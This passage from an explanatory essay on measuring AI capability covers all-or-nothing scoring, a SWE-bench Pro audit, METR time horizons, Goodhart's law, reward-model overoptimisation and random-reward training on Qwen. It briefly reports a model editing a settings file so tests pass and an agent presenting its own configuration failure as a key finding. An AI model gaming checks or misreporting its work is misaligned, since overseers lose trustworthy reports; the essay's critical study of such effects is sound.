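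Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as language models grow. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on a few hundred questions, so they also enlarged the test and found that the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the correct option ranks first. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

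Jason Wei answered in a 2023 essay, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often the right metric, because a person who asks for a sum has no use for an answer with only most of its digits correct. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied differently in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by plotting scores against the models' pretraining loss instead of their size. On several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained under metrics that give partial credit.

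The scoring rule can't account for every jump. Practice may explain some of the others, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned sudden jumps on MMLU and GSM8K into gradual ones by training every model on similar questions. Given the arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring, though, a jump in the score doesn't establish a jump in the underlying skill. Wei's point still holds, because a model can become useful suddenly even if it improved gradually.

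SWE-bench scoring is also all or nothing, because a patch must pass every test. If each repair takes 20 correct steps, the coding team's rise from 52% to 60% corresponds to a rise in per-step accuracy from 96.8% to 97.5%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the claim "X makes the model much better at each step of a repair" would be false.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

An exact scoring rule still depends on tests that accept correct work and reject incorrect work. OpenAI had documented faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. The new benchmark has longer tasks, in which a model must add a feature to an existing program without breaking anything else. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a 2026 audit of those tasks.

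An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each project ran the tests and inspected the code several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's findings. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

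The faults were of four main kinds:

- Tests that are too strict demand details the instructions never mention, so they reject working solutions.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Tests with low coverage check too little of the feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading instructions point towards behavior that the tests reject.

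Low coverage inflates scores, while the other three faults mostly lower them. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

The errors don't simply cancel. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so even a model that solved all of those must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Low coverage was the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where a competent solution ought to have failed. The model may have guessed the unstated requirement from the project's conventions or remembered it, or the reviewers may have been too severe. In any of these cases, some of the rise to 80.3% came from tasks that can't distinguish good repairs from bad ones.

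The true number of broken tasks could also be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 that the filter passed. The filter looked for the causes of failed attempts, so it is likely to have missed tests that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI has an interest in the result because it competes on the benchmark, but its models had been doing well there and it withdrew its own recommendation. It blames how the tasks were made. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task instructions leave out, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks from scratch.

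In a comparison between two models, the effect of broken tasks depends on which model passes them. If 30% of tasks reject every solution, both models fail them, and a true difference of 11.4 points on the sound tasks shrinks to 8 points overall. But if method X makes a model better at guessing what a test's author had in mind, the broken tasks could account for the whole gain.

Even sound tests check only part of what programmers want from a patch. In a March 2026 study in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, project maintainers reviewed fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed all the tests. METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the agents can do, since they might do better with more guidance or human feedback. But "resolved 60% of tasks" means that 60% of the patches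 passed the tests, not that they were ready to use.

### Undefined abilities

Many benchmarks don't clearly define the ability they are supposed to test. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only half came with an argument that they measured what they were meant to. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, and 38% reused material from older benchmarks or exams, which raises the risk of contamination.

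A benchmark may be valid even if its creators never defended its validity. But a researcher who uses it then has to make that argument, which requires a definition of what the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose one model scores five points higher than another on a test of "reasoning" made up of logic puzzles. If the test's creators haven't said whether reasoning includes reading a contract or planning an experiment, we can't tell from the scores whether that model reasons better. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for future benchmark designers.

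### How long is a task?

METR's time horizon has a much clearer definition than most metrics, and people misread it anyway. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve has two parameters, h and β, and METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

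h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon is h at p = 50% and h · (1/4)^(1/β) at p = 80%. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a one-hour horizon at 80% if β is 1, and a 15-minute horizon if β is 0.5.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months for six years. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists took METR's chart of this trend as proof that machines would soon do most of what skilled people do, some safety advocates took it as a sign of approaching catastrophe, and executives took it as a reason to change strategy. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, responded with a list of corrections, which METR (2026) published.

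A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at half the tasks that take people five hours. The most common error is to think that it can work alone for five hours, when agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. An employer also can't hand over every task shorter than five hours, because the model fails half the tasks at that length and some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

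The figures are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. They apply only to the kind of work tested. When METR used the same method on tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

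Kwa still defends the trend because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. Over that range, errors that would ruin the estimate for one model hardly change the slope of the line.

### Disputes over the time horizon

Nathan Witkin rejects this defence in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's human times are badly inflated. The times in the main set were based on about three successful attempts per task. The people who set them came mainly from METR's professional network and lacked the background that an employee would have. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for the fastest time. When METR tried issues from its own code, the programmers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. On the messier half of the original tasks, which METR considered closer to real work, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin also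 estimates that about a third of the tasks in the main set had public solutions, so premise 1 is in doubt too.

If every human time were five times too long, each horizon would be five times too long and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the inflation is probably worse for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. Suppose the times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. Measured growth by a factor of 10,000 would then really be growth by a factor of 1,000, and a doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine. Growth would be slower but still exponential. Witkin's objections weaken statements like "this model can do five hours of human work" far more than they weaken the trend. Kwa concedes that most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so METR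 could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly cybersecurity contests, and this pulled down the whole curve. Because descriptions of the tasks are public, a developer could also raise a model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

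One reader of that post raised a problem similar to the one with emergence. By the reader's figures, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks. Converting these scores into time horizons turns the nine-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 into a nearly threefold increase. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the particular curve, because other curves also produce it. The trend arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The conversion is less arbitrary than the choice of exact match because it is based on how long people took to do the tasks. But the evidence supports only the claim that the time horizon nearly tripled, not that the model became three times as capable.

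Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

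These uncertainties affect forecasts most. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results. All four fitted the existing data equally well but gave different forecasts. For the date when horizons reach 125 years, steady exponential growth gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, and one faster curve gave July 2028 to March 2032. According to the same paper, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR already cautions that its 80% figures are not independent of the 50% ones, since both come from the same two parameters.

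METR has changed the test as models improved. After expanding the task set in January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution, so the quantity it was estimating had changed slightly. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

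*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general index into METR's hours instead of using METR's own measurements. But METR itself found a gap of similar size between software and visual computer tasks. Naam's numbers are best read as another case of horizons failing to transfer between kinds of work. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

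### Top of the index, below standard at work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

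Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models attempted each of 11 tasks once, from designing a graphic to planning research, with about as much background as a new employee would get. With so few tasks, a modest lead means little. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5, so a lead of ten points could easily be due to chance.

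The index can also hide differences that its underlying benchmarks detect. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of two earlier models by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167. A company that chose a model for programming by overall score would pick the one that scored lower in software engineering.

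A partial score on the work tasks doesn't mean that the same share of the work is done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This work would earn credit on a list of requirements for a working program, a results table and a clear write-up, even though its conclusion was wrong.

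Hong and colleagues suggest that AI does better on benchmarks than in real work because designers tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade and that separate new models from old ones, and because developers sometimes train for the test. Benchmarks built from paid work share some of these limits. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect scores to rise along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do a whole job.

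### Goodhart's law

The connection between an already imperfect metric and the ability it is meant to measure can weaken further when developers train or select models to raise the metric. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version people usually quote, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

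Such a metric is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what one cares about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can go wrong.

The mildest is regressional. Suppose the proxy score U equals the true ability V plus an unrelated component ε, and both follow normal distributions. Then a model whose score is u points above average has an expected ability of only

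u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε))

points above average. If ε supplies half of the variance, half of any lead disappears. This is the same arithmetic as the luck of the best of a hundred variants, but with one important difference. Luck disappears on new questions. If ε is something stable, such as a writing style that graders like, it will raise the score on new questions too, and only a different kind of measurement will reveal it.

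In extremal cases, a relationship that held over the usual range fails outside it. When a person writes a patch, passing the tests may be a good sign that a maintainer would accept it. Agents trained hard to pass tests can write patches unlike any that people write, and for those patches, passing may be a much weaker sign.

Causal failures occur when something raises the proxy without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Students who know more do better on multiple-choice exams, but practice with the format also raises scores without adding knowledge. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, such practice had the same effect on older models.

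In the adversarial variety, another agent with its own goal exploits the proxy because somebody else relies on it. A model that edits a settings file to make the tests pass comes close to this, whether or not we describe it as having goals.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a proxy and a true objective diverge. They studied reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers then train a language model to score well on the reward model, using it as a proxy for human judgment. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers normally can't track the true objective while the proxy rises.

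The team avoided this problem by replacing human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. To put both on one scale, the team used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is

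KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the true objective improves at first, and β describes how fast the damage builds up. The proxy score kept rising as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

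With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. It falls back to its starting level at d = 4, which would take the best of about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly gentle optimiser, and few people would sample enough answers to undo all the benefit. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, since each additional training step can move the model further from its starting point.

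Larger proxies and more comparison data raised the peak gold score. A KL divergence penalty during reinforcement learning, a common precaution, acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score achievable at a given KL distance. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

These were small models by today's standards, and the gold model was itself only an imitation of human judgment. Later work has found curves of a similar shape but no simple cure. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxies and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. In a similar synthetic setup, this nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n, and also for reinforcement learning when a small KL penalty was added. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues,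 2023) reported less encouraging results, because reward models trained on the same data often share errors, which combining them can't correct. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes before the model had finished one pass through the data.

In theory, whether optimising a proxy improves the true value depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), optimising the proxy with a weak KL penalty still produces high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at a small KL divergence with almost no gain in true value,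 because the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to be light-tailed. A program that runs tests may be a riskier proxy, since a single flaw can give full marks to a patch that repairs nothing.

Benchmarks are exposed to the same pressure. Kwa notes in METR's list of corrections that any task a computer can grade can also become a training task, so to avoid overestimating real performance, a test designer would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones laboratories train on. A laboratory that tunes its models on a computer-graded test sees only the test score, which is a proxy for real performance. To find out whether real performance has peaked, it would have to have people judge the work of model versions from several points in development by hand, as Epoch AI did with finished models.

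## Disputed gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics tests

Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer are among the easiest tasks to grade. In 2025 many papers used them to train and test language models, and reported that new forms of reinforcement learning had improved the models' reasoning. Most of these papers used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The usual tests were MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, and AIME, an American school contest with 30 problems a year. Scores rose, but researchers disputed whether the new methods had caused the rise.

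### Learning from checked answers

The papers rewarded automatically checked answers, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most used GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one training problem, often 16.
2. The program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
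4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Rewards from a coin toss

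Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used this procedure but replaced the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 earlier answers by the model | 27.1 |
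| Incorrect | it matches a wrong answer that the model tends to give | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts a result in the box that the instructions ask for | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin toss carries no information about mathematics. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually raised scores by 15 to 20 points. Only rewarding no answers at all had no effect.

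Other model families behaved differently. OLMo2 improved clearly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly failed to improve or got worse with random ones. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other models. A researcher who tested only on Qwen could therefore have wrongly concluded that almost any reward was effective.

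The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and incorrect and random rewards each added 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

### A starting score that was too low

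Part of the apparent gain came from the untrained model's low reported score of 49.4%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many models under the same conditions and measured that untrained model at 64.3%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most gave the untrained model a score well below the official or standardised figure. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly tested. The likely reasons include an unsuitable prompt or sampling temperature, a tight limit on answer length, or a grading program that could not find the answer in the text.

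With a starting score of 64.3%, the random reward's gain would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the format reward would have slightly lowered the model's score. But this calculation itself breaches premise 4 because it compares scores from two test set-ups, and the better set-up might have raised the scores after training as well. Chandak and colleagues concede a related weakness, which is that some of their reference scores come from tests that showed the model worked examples first. The papers had not ruled out the simpler explanation that a better prompt would have done as much as the training, though this comparison doesn't show that the methods failed.

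The best evidence for that explanation is in an appendix by Shao and colleagues. Changing only the prompt, with no training, raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.4% to between 55.8% and 68.8%. The highest score, a gain of 19.4 points, came from putting a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", mock Latin filler text, before each problem. The team featured this result in its follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. Tidier answers explain only part of the improvement, because the share of answers that the grader could read rose by just five points. After training, models that had started from three quite different prompts reached similar scores. The gain from training therefore depended heavily on how badly the chosen prompt suited the untrained model.

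### Finishing the question from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems. The team cut off each MATH-500 problem after 60% of its text and let the model continue. The task in one problem is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given a fragment that ended before 2²⁴ appeared, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 instead produced a question about divisors.

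Given only part of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a collection released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Its results on AIME contest problems also differed by date, with six of the 30 problems from 2024 completed and none from 2025. Guessing can't produce this pattern, so it is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data in some form.

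It doesn't follow that recall produced the gains. To test that, the team generated new arithmetic problems, strings of up to 20 operations on whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers are long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have taught it very little. For an answer a and a correct value b, the team used instead

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

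where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is 1 for a perfect answer and falls as the absolute and relative errors grow. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards it improved steadily, until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. When the team inverted the reward, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed.

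The team concludes that random rewards succeed because of contamination and not because of Qwen's mathematical strength. Ruling out mathematical strength goes too far, because the long decimal arithmetic used as a control differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. Skill at setting up equations, for example, could help on competition problems but be useless for multiplying fractions. A better control would have been new problems that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty, just as the GSM1k team wrote new problems to match a school arithmetic test.

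### How noise can strengthen a habit

None of this explains why random rewards should change a model in any consistent direction. Without clipping, the expected update would be zero, because every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as an equally large negative one. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits updates and can also hide contamination from detectors.

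Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% in one round of updates, the algorithm stops applying updates that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. The reverse happens after a fall of more than 20%. In both cases, the average push is back towards the old probability. But a token that started at 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, so the only net push it can receive is upwards. A token that started at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. Over hundreds of updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO came to favour whichever choice was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

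On this account, random rewards help only a model that already has habits worth strengthening, and the two camps disagree about which habit was strengthened. Shao and colleagues point to "code reasoning". Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 95%. Forcing the model to begin with a sentence about using Python, without any of this training, raised its score by 15 points, while the same sentence cut Llama 3.1's score by more than half.

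Code reasoning can't explain all of the gains. If the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 95% and each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, the score would rise by about 10 points, half of the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model for incorrect answers that contained no Python, and it gained as much on MATH-500 as before, though less on harder tests. They describe code as one example of a habit that training can bring out. Another is avoiding repetition, and rewarding answers for that alone also raised Qwen's scores.

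*Reasoning or Memorization?* accepts the clipping mechanism but argues that the habit it strengthens is recall, because the tokens of a memorised solution already have high probabilities. The two accounts may overlap. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, suggested in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen may have trained on MATH problems with the numbers changed. The model stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem are changed, but it stops writing code when the problem is retold as a different story. Training on such near-copies would teach both the wording of the test and a way of solving it.

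*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for recall inside the network and identifies layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to memory. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also result from better formatting or a lucky second attempt. The method therefore partly assumes the recall it is trying to prove.

### A challenge to both explanations

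In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as explanations for the gains from random rewards. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, but their runs without it also varied widely and occasionally did well by chance, so the results conflict less than the conclusions. Chen and colleagues add that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. With random rewards, however, the ordinary signal averages out to zero, so a small but consistent bias from clipping could still matter more over hundreds of steps.

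As evidence against contamination, they report that random rewards also helped a Llama model that had first been trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training became unstable. By their own account, however, both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, which weakens this evidence. The starting score also seems low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for a much smaller model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, with a length limit four times as high. Part of the Llama model's gain may therefore have come from learning to finish its answers within the limit.

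Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by c(G − c)/G on average, which shrinks as c approaches G. But perfect rewards would have given those answers a total advantage of c(G − c)/G, so random rewards give them none on average, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

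Random rewards most plausibly brought out a mixture of better formatting, useful habits and remembered problems, in proportions nobody has measured. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, likewise attribute the conflicting results in this literature to how well a model already suits the task. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues supposed that training was bringing out useful reasoning from pretraining, and left the mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, they propose clipping as the explanation and add that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

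### Which gains survived

Many of the disputed gains were also small compared with the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines which tokens the software draws. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on a set of 40 contest problems. Moving a model to different computers changed its AIME score by up to eight points, even after averaging over several seeds. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

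In a retest with ten runs per model, most of the reinforcement-learning methods made no clear difference to the scores of small models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests had been reported for the OpenRS models. In the retest, the best of them scored 31.3% on AIME 2024 and its starting model scored 28.7%, a difference smaller than its uncertainty. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, still outperformed it by about eight points on both AIME 2024 (37.0%) and AIME 2025 (30.3%).

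Reinforcement learning also clearly improved models that had not yet been trained to reason. The table gives Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with Oat-Zero, a method that rewards correct answers. The last column, from *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gives the share of problems that the model, before this training, could complete word for word from the first 60% of their text.

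| Test | Before training | After Oat-Zero | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.3% | 79.4% | 54.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.7% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 17.3% | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The two AIME rows fit the view that training helps the model recall problems it has memorized, though AIME 2025 may just be too hard for this model. Recall can't explain the result on Minerva Math, where the model's score doubled even though it could complete only one of the 272 problems from memory. Practice with the answer format might explain that gain.

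The claim that correct rewards improve mathematical performance held up for several model families, on newly generated arithmetic and, in DeepScaleR's case, on a newer contest. The idea that a model can learn to reason from its own confidence, a single example or flawed answers is not supported as a general claim, because the evidence came mostly from models that also improved when rewarded at random. Even the successful methods seldom beat the version of Qwen that its developers had fine-tuned. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, scoring higher on five of six tests.

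The experiments with Qwen2.5 used small models and short training runs. Lambert points out that leading laboratories use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, and he expects training at that scale to teach new behavior. The experiments are not evidence against his prediction.

### A placebo for training

A drug trial gives some patients a placebo, so that the researchers can subtract whatever improvement comes from being treated at all. Random rewards can play the same part here. A team with a new reward would train a second copy of its model on the same problems, with the same prompts and number of steps, but assign the rewards by chance. The total gain then splits in two:

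gain = (random − untrained) + (new reward − random)

A gain from a new reward is evidence for that reward only to the extent that it exceeds the gain from random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points. Training on a single example raised it by 26.0 points, 4.6 more than random rewards, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards. Rewarding answers for their format raised it by 13.8 points, 7.6 fewer than random rewards.

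This control would have exposed most of the problems early, and one such run takes only about a day on eight graphics processors. A low starting score doesn't distort the comparison, because both trained copies have had the same chance to adapt to the prompt. The comparison also mostly removes the effect of habits that any training would strengthen. The team would have learned that its result depended on Qwen before it knew why. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented in 2026, recommends such controls along with tests on several model families.

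One run with random rewards is not enough, because the results vary so much. The team would need to report the average and spread of several runs of each kind. The subtraction is also only approximate. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code first rose and then fell as its reasoning in words improved, so the effects of the two kinds of training are not simply additive. Rewarding correct answers could also strengthen recall of leaked problems more than random rewards do, so the difference would still include some contamination. Testing both copies on new problems would reveal that.

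The coding team could run the same check if its method X were a new reward. Suppose the baseline resolved 52% of the tasks, a copy trained with random rewards resolved 58%, and X resolved 60%. The team could then attribute only two points of X's eight-point gain over the baseline to its reward, and 500 tasks are too few to distinguish a two-point difference from chance.

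## Reward hacking while a model is being tested

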